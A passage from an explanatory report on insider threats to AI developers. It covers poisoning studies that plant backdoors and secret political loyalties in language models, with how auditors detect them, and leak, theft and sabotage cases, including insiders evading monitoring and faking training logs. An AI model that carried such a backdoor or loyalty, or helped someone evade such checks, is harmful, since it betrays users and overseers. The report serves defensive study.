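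Filtering has its own limits. The institute warns that filters for web-scale data make mistakes and can lower the quality of the remaining data. A developer also can't filter out knowledge that its customers want, and much of what makes a model good at hacking also makes it good at programming. Filtering out knowledge of weapons wouldn't protect against a secret loyalty, because an attacker can add a motive without changing what the model knows.

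In the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, Saad Hossain, who led the *TamperBench* study, said that today's defences "don't yet appear strong enough" to guarantee that a public model stays safe.

### Planting a backdoor with 250 documents

Fine-tuning a model requires its weights or a customer account, but poisoning its pretraining data may require only a website. Most earlier studies assumed that a poisoner controlled a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1 per cent. For a large model, that would be an impractical amount of text to supply, so larger models seemed safer.

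Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many poisoned documents it takes to change a model's behavior. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Each poisoned document began with normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens. The researchers wanted a model that would produce gibberish after the trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

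The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. An increase of 50 meant noticeably degraded text, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The standard amount of training data in the experiment was 20 tokens per parameter. For the 13-billion-parameter model this gives

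420,000 ÷ (20 × 13 billion) = 420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.00016 per cent,

or one token in about 620,000. For the 600-million-parameter model the same documents made up 0.0035 per cent of 12 billion tokens, or one in about 29,000. The share fell by a factor of more than 20 and the attack worked just as well. If a model had 10 trillion tokens of training data, 250 such documents would be one token in 24 million, but nobody has shown that they would be enough at that scale. Banerjee and Aarne take the study to suggest that a small number of samples can poison models of any size. That goes beyond the evidence, which stops at 13 billion parameters.

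The backdoor only made the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. This would be annoying and could perhaps disrupt a service, but the backdoor did not make the model leak data, write unsafe code or obey the attacker. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it straight after pretraining, so the main experiment does not show whether such a backdoor survives post-training. In a second experiment, they taught a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German at a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

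They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them, and the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not on the amount of clean data. This backdoor is more harmful, but planting it requires access to the fine-tuning data.

### A backdoor that survives post-training

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried something closer to a real attack. They wanted an AI agent to download and run a script from the attacker's server whenever it encountered a trigger. Because the attacker can change the script at any time, this gives lasting control over the user's machine. The team, which included several Anthropic researchers, trained three models, each on 100 billion tokens of which 0.1 per cent were poisoned, and then applied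 the usual post-training with clean data.

They tried two triggers. One was a string of rare characters that the attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear on that company's machines without the attacker's help. The table gives the share of about 1,000 test prompts on which the finished agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts.

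| Parameters | File path with company name | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Allowing 32 attempts makes the attack look a little more effective than it is, since the overall success rate of 92.7 per cent is compatible with a rate as low as 8 per cent on any one attempt. Hu and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker only needs to succeed once, which seems fair for this kind of attack.

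Post-training did not remove the backdoor. The base models rarely produced the command because they had not yet learned to act as agents, and the clean training that taught them to do so made them produce it more often. Normal tests would not have caught the backdoor. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent on general benchmarks, while the clean model averaged 58.3 per cent. On prompts without the trigger, the poisoned agents produced the command in at most 0.06 per cent of samples.

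However, at 0.1 per cent, the attacker has to get about 500,000 documents into the training set, far more than 250. When Hu and colleagues tried 2,500 documents with the rare string on the largest model, the success rate fell to 1.4 per cent. Those short documents totalled about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than Souly and colleagues needed for a reliable gibberish backdoor. Making a model produce gibberish on cue is evidently much easier than making it carry out a specific harmful action after post-training. The 1.4 per cent comes from a single training run, and results varied a lot between runs. The comparison run at 0.1 per cent scored 20.0 per cent, about twice the average of the three runs at that level.

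The effect on much larger models is also unclear, because the largest model tested had 4 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The backdoor grew stronger with size in every version of the experiment, and Hu and colleagues expect leading models to be at least as vulnerable. Banerjee and Aarne cite a separate study of 24 models in which larger ones learned harmful behaviour faster from small amounts of poisoned data. Hu and colleagues also assumed that the poisoned documents had already reached the training set, so they did not test whether a developer's filters would have removed them.

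*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models (2026)* points out that researchers have mostly tested backdoor defences on cases where 5 per cent or less of the training data is poisoned, because an outside attacker has to avoid notice. A malicious model builder can poison most or all of the data. A defence that passes the usual tests may therefore fail against the people with the most access.

### Can auditors find what somebody planted?

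An auditor with black-box access can only send a model prompts and read its answers. White-box access adds the weights and the model's internal activity while it works. A third kind of access lets the auditor inspect the training data.

Lamerton and Roger tested black-box auditing on secret loyalties they had built themselves. They fine-tuned three versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 model, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, to favour one politician. When a user expressed extreme views that would benefit the politician if acted on, the model encouraged the user to act on them, even violently. Otherwise it behaved like an ordinary assistant. The loyalty appeared in about 70 per cent of the conversations meant to bring it out, compared with at most 2.5 per cent of similar conversations without the extreme views and at most 1 per cent of those about a different politician.

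Training the loyalty into the 7-billion-parameter model took the full file of about 60,000 samples. In the same set-up, the researchers needed fewer than 900 to teach the model a simple backdoor, in which it responds to a fixed phrase with a fixed sentence. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* had predicted such a gap, arguing that a model needs more data to learn whose interests to serve and how to serve them in new situations. A larger number of poisoned samples gives a data filter more chances to catch some of them.

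The auditors used five techniques, including direct questions and prompts that started the model's reply with the first words of a confession. They made 30 attempts with each technique and repeated the exercise with different amounts of prior knowledge. They found nothing when they knew only that the model might have a secret loyalty, or when they knew which circumstances triggered it. Once they knew the politician's name, the best technique succeeded in 17 per cent of attempts. Petri, a tool that uses an AI agent to conduct audits, could not reliably distinguish the loyal models from unmodified ones unless it was given both the name and the circumstances.

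*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, treats prototypes of this kind as a reason to start work on defences now. In January 2026, the research organisation Forethought had written in *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty at that time. Lamerton and Roger's results show that this was too optimistic about narrow loyalties. They leave open whether audits would catch the kind that worries Forethought most, in which the model pursues its hidden goal all the time. Such a model would have many more opportunities to reveal its loyalty, but it might also be better at hiding it.

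Inspecting the data worked better. Lamerton and Roger mixed poisoned conversations into ordinary ones, drew 100 at random and had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate how concerning each was from 1 to 5. When 12.5 per cent of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were poisoned. At 6.25 per cent, three of five were, and at 3.125 per cent, one of three. These numbers are very small, but even one poisoned conversation gives an investigator something to follow up. Haiku probably missed more than it caught, since a sample of 100 at the highest share should contain 12 or 13 poisoned conversations and only five received the top rating.

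Random sampling would almost certainly miss the 250-document backdoor. If all the documents in the 13-billion-parameter model's training set were as long as the poisoned ones, there would be about 155 million of them, and a random sample of 100 would have roughly a one in 6,000 chance of including a poisoned one. The developer would have to filter the whole set. A filter that caught all 250 poisoned documents but wrongly flagged one clean document in a thousand would also flag about 155,000 clean ones. The developer could discard everything flagged without much loss, but would struggle to tell from those documents whether anyone had attacked it.

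Hu and colleagues think that filters need to catch almost all of the poison. This seems too pessimistic for the gibberish backdoor. A filter that removed 150 of the 250 poisoned documents would probably have stopped the attack, since 100 were too few, although an attacker who expected this could plant more. Hu and colleagues' own poison would be harder to filter because the documents that worked best stated the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose, such as a routine note about a software fix, and so had no unusual format to detect.

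The strongest results come from looking inside the model. Lamerton and Roger describe a blind test by Marks and colleagues, in which one group trained models with hidden objectives and others tried to find those objectives. Direct questioning never worked under realistic conditions, but auditors could recover hidden objectives using sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. MacDiarmid and colleagues detected backdoored models with linear probes, simple classifiers that take the same internal activity as input. It isn't known whether probes would work on a model whose maker had trained it to defeat them. Lamerton and Roger did not try white-box methods on their own loyal models, but encourage others to do so.

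### Do defenders have the advantage?

Banerjee, who has done as much as anyone to publicise secret loyalties, argued in May 2026 that they are easier to defend against than accidental misalignment. But Banerjee does not claim that the defence is easy, and is not confident that leading companies have the necessary monitoring in place.

Part of the reasoning is that a secret loyalty has to benefit somebody, and the number of possible beneficiaries is limited. Banerjee counts about 25 high-priority candidates, such as senior officials in rival states and the heads of AI companies, and between 500 and 2,000 if the list includes every insider with access to the training machines. Auditors can test for each candidate by name, but nobody can list all the ways a model might go wrong by accident.

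Lamerton and Roger's data offer some support for this. A technique that works in only 17 per cent of attempts can still be useful, because an auditor can make many attempts. With the right name, the five techniques together exposed the loyalty in between five and nine of 150 answers from each of the three main models, and in none from the untouched ones. Trying 25 names in this way would take fewer than 4,000 answers, which costs very little. But the techniques almost stopped working when the researchers diluted the poisoned data with ordinary conversations. The five techniques exposed the loyalty in one, one and none of 150 answers from each of three models trained that way, though these models were nearly as loyal as the others.

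An auditor could vary the circumstances as well as the name. Lamerton and Roger suggest about 20 automated conversations for each combination and call searching them all prohibitive. Testing 25 names in, say, 100 sets of circumstances would take 50,000 conversations, which a large developer could probably afford, but testing 2,000 names would take 4 million. Guessing the right circumstances may be harder than paying for the search. The auditor would also have to compare the results with an untouched model, because the smallest untouched Qwen model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of audits when Petri was told exactly what to look for.

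Banerjee also expects attackers to rely on AI systems that do research, since training a sophisticated loyalty into a model is probably too hard for one person. The attacker would have to instruct the AI in fairly plain language, so a company could monitor its employees' chat logs instead of trying to interpret the reasoning of its most capable models. Monitoring chat logs is a good idea for ordinary employees, but Banerjee worries most about company leaders and states, and says in the same post that senior executives can bypass monitoring.

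Another advantage is that models from different companies should have unrelated loyalties, because one attacker is unlikely to get into every leading lab. A government could therefore have models from several companies check one another's work. Accidental misalignment, by contrast, might affect all of them at once. Cross-checking would also be much less useful if one company moved far ahead of the rest, and Banerjee thinks such a lead is more likely than not.

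Catching an attacker also does more lasting good than catching an accidental fault, because the company can dismiss the person responsible and retrain the model. Banerjee admits that this is less effective against a foreign intelligence service. Defenders might also be able to run an attacker's method themselves and learn what traces it leaves. Banerjee calls this a weak claim, meaning only that such traces might exist.

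Nearly all of these advantages depend on controls the developer must already have in place. Forethought describes three situations. In the best one, a company keeps a tamper-proof record of everything that goes into training, prevents anyone from swapping the deployed model for another, and audits the finished model. Forethought thinks defenders would then have a strong advantage. Without the training record, it expects that audits would ultimately not be reliable enough. If the company also can't prevent a swap, an attacker doesn't need to poison anything, and better auditing wouldn't help because the auditors would have examined the wrong weights. In January 2026, Forethought suspected that leading AI companies were in this last situation.

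## What has been taken from AI developers, and how?

The public record of thefts from AI developers is short. Two sets of weights leaked, one in 2023 and one in 2024, each from a copy the developer had chosen to distribute. The best-known cases against insiders concern documents and a hidden microphone, and none includes a charge of taking weights.

### Two models leaked through people who were allowed to have them

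Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on 24 February 2023. It gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved case by case, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. A week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the files. Nobody has publicly established who posted it. The person may have been an approved researcher or got the files from one, but there is no sign that anyone broke into Meta's systems.

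The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also share pieces of it with others. Meta sent takedown notices to websites, but there was no central server to shut down, and each new download created another copy. Within about a week, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published software that ran the smallest LLaMA model on a laptop. That month, researchers at Stanford fine-tuned that model to follow instructions for less than $600, and anyone with a leaked copy could have done the same.

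The leaked LLaMA models were base models that Meta had not trained to refuse requests, so there was hardly any alignment work for the leak to undo. Meta did lose the ability to choose who used the models and to withdraw them if they proved dangerous. In July 2023, it voluntarily gave up most of that control over the next version, Llama 2, by publishing the weights for almost anyone to download.

The second leak came from a customer of the French company Mistral. In late January 2024 an anonymous account uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and users noticed that its answers closely resembled those of one of Mistral's commercial models. Within days Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed on X that an over-enthusiastic employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. He said it was a compressed copy of an older model, which Mistral had built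 on Llama 2 and distributed quite openly so that a few customers could get started.

Mensch said the copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can show where a file came from. A watermark may help a company identify which customer leaked a model, but it cannot undo the leak. Mensch suggested that the uploader credit Mistral, but did not demand that they delete the file. Other users had copied it by then, and some converted the compressed weights into a form they could fine-tune.

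Mistral could decide which customers received the weights but not which of a customer's employees could read them. In any on-premises deployment, the developer likewise depends on the customer to keep the weights secure.

### Has anyone stolen weights from a developer's own systems?

RAND's 2024 report refers to a known case in which weights leaked irreversibly, and its description fits Meta's LLaMA. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025. Both can be right, because RAND was describing a leak rather than a theft. In the Meta and Mistral leaks, the companies let the weights leave their systems, and the recipients, or someone close to them, passed the files on without permission. No developer appears to have confirmed a theft of weights from its own systems in 2026 either.

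This is only mildly reassuring, because a developer may never notice that someone has copied its weights. A spy agency that stole a model would have good reason to keep quiet, and the company might also keep quiet out of embarrassment. But terabytes of weights are much harder to move unnoticed than documents.

Slow detection is another reason for caution. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, started uploading confidential documents in May 2022, and Google found the uploads 19 months later. Leading developers now replace their models every few months, so if a theft of weights took as long to discover, the stolen model would be several generations old before anyone could confirm the theft.

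### How Linwei Ding copied Google's documents

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. The job gave him permission to read confidential material about the chips, the machines and the programs that coordinate them. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged in its *Superseding Indictment* (2025) that he copied the contents of Google's files into a note-taking application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account.

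Prosecutors said this method helped him avoid immediate detection but did not explain why. A likely reason is that a newly made PDF has no visible connection to the document it came from, so software that watches for particular files or labels would not recognise it. Google had two-factor login, registered devices and a system that monitored certain data transfers. These measures are good at keeping outsiders out, but Ding had permission to open what he copied.

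Most of the dates below come from the indictment.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 | Ding makes the first upload to a personal account |
| June 2022 | Emails show that Rongshu, a Chinese start-up, has offered him the post of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month |
| 2 May 2023 | He makes the last upload to that account, which now holds more than 1,000 confidential files |
| By 30 May 2023 | He has founded his own Chinese start-up, Zhisuan |
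| 24 November 2023 | He presents Zhisuan to investors at a conference in Beijing |
| 2 December 2023 | He uploads more files, from China, to a second personal account, and Google notices |
| 8 December 2023 | He tells a Google investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signs a statement that he has destroyed all copies |
| 26 December 2023 | He resigns |
| 29 December 2023 | Google learns of the Beijing presentation, suspends his access, searches his network history and finds the earlier uploads |
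| 6 January 2024 | The FBI searches his home, a day before his one-way flight to Beijing |

Google got its first warning on or soon after 2 December, but it covered only the latest uploads. No one searched the logs that showed the earlier ones until three weeks later, after news of a public talk.

Those weeks made a difference. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, reports in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage And Theft* that Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. That puts the download after the statement in which he swore that he had no copies left. If Google had searched his history on 8 December instead of accepting his word, it would probably have found the uploads before he made the download. The files would still have been in an account he controlled, so an earlier search would have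 limited the damage without undoing it.

Ding had also arranged to appear to be in California. According to the indictment, another employee scanned Ding's entry badge at a Google building on 4, 6 and 8 December while Ding was in China. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) identifies the helper as one of Ding's former interns. Google had an automatic check that alerted its security team if an employee's badge and network login were in different places. But prosecutors say investigators discovered the false scans on about 29 December by watching footage of the entrance.

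Jurors heard that he had taken more than 2,000 pages, and prosecutors said 105 of the documents contained trade secrets. The trade secrets covered Google's own AI chips, its systems built on other companies' chips, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Expert witnesses said the documents would let him "skip huge parts of the design process", work that had taken Google more than ten years. No one could have used the documents to run or alter a Google model.

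The defence said that Ding never used the files, passed them on or tried to sell them. The Wire China reports that prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded them to anyone. But he told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, which makes the defence's account that he was keeping notes on his own work hard to accept in full.

### How many people could open the files?

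To convict Ding of stealing trade secrets, prosecutors had to show that Google had taken reasonable measures to protect them. His lawyers disputed this, saying that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents. They also said that some of the documents had no confidentiality notice and that nobody seemed to understand the labelling system, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

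In the indictment, however, prosecutors said that Google restricted the trade secrets to a subset of employees whose work related to them. The two accounts may describe different documents, since the defence spoke of many of the 105, not all. The jury accepted that Google's measures were reasonable, and the judge later upheld that part of the verdict. Those measures met the legal standard but did not stop an engineer from uploading confidential files for almost a year.

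If the defence's figure of 160,000 is right, far too many people had access. Sella Nevo's calculation about 50 employees with access to weights can be repeated with that number. For at least a 50% chance that none of them leaks, each person's chance of leaking could be no more than about one in 230,000. Even allowing for leakers who cluster, no company could screen that many people to anything close to that standard.

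### What happened to the espionage charges

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts, seven for theft of trade secrets and seven for economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that on 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government. Ding had applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, and an internal memo described plans to sell to state bodies. According to MLex, a legal news service, Chhabria wrote that this only suggested "an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

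Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September for the seven thefts, each of which carried a maximum of ten years. Miller (2026) reports a sentence of one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a fine of $2,500. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) puts the fine at $25,000. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

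The ruling shows how much harder it is to prove espionage than theft. Google's logs could show what Ding had uploaded and when, but not whom he hoped to benefit. Courts may therefore treat and sentence a damaging leak as an ordinary commercial crime, even if the developer worries mainly about foreign governments.

### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

People can try to overhear secrets they have no permission to read. US prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national who joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025, of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room around 28 September 2026. OpenAI staff found the device on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), meetings in the room often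 dealt with unpublished research and product plans, and Alfozan had no authority to enter it.

The room had no camera at the time, but *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) reports that cameras elsewhere in the office had filmed Alfozan near the room nearly a dozen times in September. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, which the FBI says filmed him entering and checking behind the television. Staff also opened an unattended bag and found a similar recorder next to his wallet and identification. FBI agents arrested him on 9 October, 11 days after the alleged installation, and OpenAI dismissed him.

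The complaint also alleges that he repeatedly used a workplace software tool to ask about building addresses, meeting rooms, and the rooms' capacities and calendars. Someone planning to bug an office can use a room calendar to find out where the important conversations will take place. Few companies would think of a room calendar as sensitive, and their rules on access to weights and code would not normally cover this kind of information.

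OpenAI said that "at this time" it had no indications that Alfozan had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data. It said this early in the investigation, and the wording leaves room for later discoveries. Constantin (2026), in *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*, later put the company's position more firmly, writing that OpenAI says no such material was taken. The recorder's contents were encrypted, and as of mid-October nobody had said publicly what it had captured or whether investigators could read it.

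Prosecutors did not at first allege a motive or foreign direction. In a filing a few days later, they said that Alfozan had communicated frequently with a member of the Saudi royal family, who had repeatedly tried to recruit him to a new AI venture. They also said that a Saudi military official had paid for his wife's flight out of the country the day after his arrest (Associated Press, *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly*, 2026). Alfozan had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for 12 October.

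His lawyers answered that the trip was for two months of paternity leave and that he had bought the family's tickets more than two weeks before the alleged installation. They also said he had lived in the United States for 15 years and was weeks away from citizenship. The judge refused to release him before trial.

These remain allegations. The only charge is using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. Unlike economic espionage, this charge does not require proof that a foreign government stood to benefit. A lack of such proof undid half of the Ding verdict, but it should matter less here. The trial begins on 20 January 2027, according to *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026).

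### xAI's claims about Xuechen Li

The case of Xuechen Li is less clear. Li was an engineer at xAI who worked on the Grok models and then accepted a job at OpenAI. In August 2025 xAI sued, alleging that Li had copied confidential files to a personal device in July and tried to hide it. xAI says Li admitted at a meeting in mid-August to taking files. If so, the company noticed within about three weeks. Here again, an employee allegedly copied material that was available through the job.

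xAI then sued OpenAI as well, and that case failed. On 15 June 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed it, finding that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take trade secrets, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* adds that xAI had already rewritten its complaint once and may not do so again.

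Lin found no plausible claim that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used xAI's secrets. At that stage a judge asks only whether the claims, if true, would amount to a case, so the dismissal does not settle the separate question of whether Li did anything wrong. The ruling does illustrate that a developer can search its own logs to find out what an employee copied but usually can't see what happened to the information at a competitor.

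### Why know-how is harder to contain than weights

Weights are files, so a developer can in principle list every copy, decide who may read it and watch for large transfers. An algorithmic insight, the kind of know-how that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out to protect, may instead be spread across source code, documents, messages, experiments and the memories of the people who worked on it. A few lines of code, a short conversation or a glance at a screen may be enough to pass it on.

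If each page Ding took had filled a megabyte, 2,000 pages would have come to 2 gigabytes, or a five-hundredth of a terabyte. An egress limit strict enough to stop that would also stop much ordinary work. Someone who carries a recorder out of the building or remembers the result of an experiment sends nothing over the company's network.

People also need know-how to do their jobs, but they don't always need a copy of the weights. An engineer can often test a model through an interface without being able to copy it, whereas a researcher can't use an idea without learning it. When the researcher leaves, the company can take back the laptop and cancel the account, but the researcher still knows the idea. Much of what people take with them is ordinary professional skill, which they are free to use, and it can be hard to distinguish from trade secrets.

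Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalisation, or dividing knowledge so that few people or systems hold a complete insight. They describe five levels of protection. The first two mostly extend ordinary corporate security and limit information to people who need it. The third adds formal classification of secrets, separate network segments, and programmes to detect insiders. The top two levels, meant to defend against highly capable states, could require isolated facilities, intensive vetting, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Some of these measures might take years to prepare and need government help.

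Even the lower levels might have reduced what Ding could take. He worked mainly on software for graphics processors, which Google buys from another company, but he was also authorised to see detailed designs of the chips Google develops itself, and he stole some of those. Narrower access might have denied him the chip designs, but he could still have copied whatever his own work required.

If the allegations are true, physical security failed to enforce compartmentalisation in Alfozan's case. OpenAI had decided that he should not be in the room, but he could apparently get into it. Rules about who may know something have to cover walls, doors and television sets as well as computer accounts.

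Strict compartments hurt research because people who cannot discuss their work miss each other's mistakes and repeat each other's experiments. They could hurt safety research in particular, since colleagues cannot spot a flawed data filter or model test if they cannot see how it was done. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues let each organisation decide which insights deserve protection.

For alignment, some secrets are more important to guard than others. Stolen know-how, like a stolen copy of the weights, leaves the model that customers use unchanged, but it can help someone else build a capable model sooner, with whatever safeguards they choose. That was the main danger in what Ding took. The details of a developer's data filters are a more direct concern, because the operatives in Banerjee and Aarne's 2028 scenario needed them to poison a coding agent. A developer concerned about alignment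 would therefore have more reason to restrict its exact filter settings than its chip designs, although the designs may be worth far more to a competitor.

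## What have insiders changed without permission?

The best-documented cases of tampering, as opposed to theft, come from two companies. In 2024, ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, accused an intern of interfering with its training runs. Elon Musk's company xAI reported two unapproved changes to the system prompt of its chatbot Grok in 2025.

### The intern at ByteDance

In August 2024, ByteDance dismissed Tian Keyu, a Peking University student who had joined its commercial technology team as an intern in 2021. In an internal notice that November, the company said he had written and altered code in June and July to attack a research project's training runs, because he was unhappy with how the team allocated resources. *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026), a report by 凤凰网科技, the technology desk of the Chinese news site ifeng, quotes the notice. It also cites people inside ByteDance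 who said the company first left the matter to his university and sued only after he repeatedly blamed another intern. Tian denies blaming anyone else.

ByteDance sought 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in the suit, Mo and Goh reported for Reuters. It also sought 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology, according to TechNode.

By then, posts on Chinese social media were describing something like a virus in the training system, altered parameters and up to $10 million in damage, according to Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'*. ByteDance said that the rumours about 8,000 GPUs (the chips used for training) and huge losses were "seriously exaggerated", and that its commercial projects and large models were unaffected. Fortune's headline still presented the $10 million figure as fact.

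The dispute came back in October 2026, when news broke that Tian's new company had raised nearly $30 million. Tian gave his version on a podcast, and within a day former colleagues published a long rebuttal. The table draws on 字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026), a Chinese news feature that compares the accounts.

| | ByteDance | Tian | Former colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | June and July 2024 | About five times in about ten days | March to the end of July 2024 |
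| Target | A research project's training runs | One other intern's jobs | Two projects: LlamaGen (images) and Goku (video) |
| Method | Writing and altering code | A program, written by GPT, that stopped or jammed the jobs | Altered training code and weights, and a back door carried in a checkpoint |
| Motive | Unhappiness with the allocation of resources | Anger that the other intern was stopping colleagues' jobs | Competition for GPUs, which were moving to Goku |

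The claim about checkpoints therefore comes from the colleagues, not from ByteDance, whose notices mention only code. Five people signed the rebuttal. 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) found that two of the three people named on an earlier version were joint first authors on Goku. The colleagues were in a position to know, but they also say he wrecked months of their work, so they have reasons to exaggerate the damage. Their account is hard to reconcile with ByteDance's assurance that its large models were unharmed, since they describe Goku as a major company project, but ByteDance has reasons to play down the damage.

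Even in Tian's version, access control failed seriously, because an intern was able to stop a colleague's training jobs about five times without approval. Tian called stopping the jobs a "vigilante act" and admitted it was wrong.

### What the court decided

A Beijing court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit his wages, but rejected ByteDance's claim for 8 million yuan and its demand for an apology. 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026) relays this from Bloomberg, which saw the ruling. The forfeited wages may be part of the 500,000 yuan, which Tian says equals three years of intern's pay plus some of the company's legal costs. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026.

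The judgment is not public, and breach of contract would be consistent with either version of events, so outsiders cannot tell which one the judges accepted. 字母榜 found no court ruling on the colleagues' wider allegations.

Another engineer in Beijing received a far heavier penalty. IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) reports that a court sentenced an algorithm engineer named Wang to five years and ten months in prison and ordered him to pay his company about 204,000 yuan, in what it calls the city's first criminal case over damage to an AI model. 华龙网's *员工为干私活腾空间用代码17小时删光公司89TB数据，被判赔20.4万元* (2026) appears to concern the same case, since the sum and the date match. It describes a highly conspicuous form of tampering, in which an employee deleted 89 terabytes of company data in 17 hours to make room for private work.

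### Why sabotage can pass for bad luck

Large training runs often fail. *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫* (2026), a commentary published on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), cites Meta's figures for Llama 3, whose training on 16,384 GPUs was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If failures rise in proportion to the number of GPUs, a 500-GPU cluster would fail roughly once every four days.

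虎嗅网's *双面田柯宇* (2026), a reconstruction that relies mostly on the colleagues' rebuttal, reports that Goku ran on hundreds of GPUs. The colleagues say its training at first broke off every day or two, which a team with new equipment might see as normal early problems. Later it could hardly run for two or three hours. The team realised that something was badly wrong, and engineers in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns watching the runs around the clock. They were looking for a broken machine or a mistake in the mathematics, and nobody suspected that a person was responsible.

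Testing the machines one at a time doesn't help much either. Suppose a planted fault strikes each of 100 machines at random, on average once every 300 hours. The machines wait for one another, so a fault in any of them stalls the whole job, which happens about every three hours. An engineer who tests one machine alone for a day has only about an 8 per cent chance of seeing the fault. These numbers are invented, but the colleagues also describe suspect machines behaving normally when engineers tested them alone.

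The colleagues also accuse Tian of making the evidence unreliable. A training program normally shuffles its data in an order that engineers can reproduce, so they can replay a failed run and look for the cause. The colleagues say he made the order different every time and enlarged the steps by which training adjusts the weights, while the logs kept showing normal values for those steps. 虎嗅网's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026) compares this to a car whose speedometer shows a steady speed while the accelerator is on the floor. Someone who can edit a program can often also edit the code that monitors it if both run on the same machines.

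Tian was in the group chat where engineers discussed the failures, and he attended the meetings. The colleagues allege that he adjusted his code to evade the search. This allegation is hard to verify, but the risk exists whoever the culprit is, because every insider can learn from an open investigation which explanations the team has ruled out.

According to the colleagues, the search ended partly by luck. On 30 July 2024, a team member who was troubleshooting came across altered code in the standard training software on one machine. Login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owner had logged in. Tian said he had wanted to study the code, and the team did not pursue the matter further that day. On 31 July, another colleague found suspicious scripts in Tian's personal folder.

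If the colleagues are right, this was sabotage in Banerjee's sense. Subversion could use the same access and would probably be harder to notice. The Goku team investigated because its runs kept crashing. An insider who changed what a model learned but let training finish normally would give colleagues much less reason to investigate.

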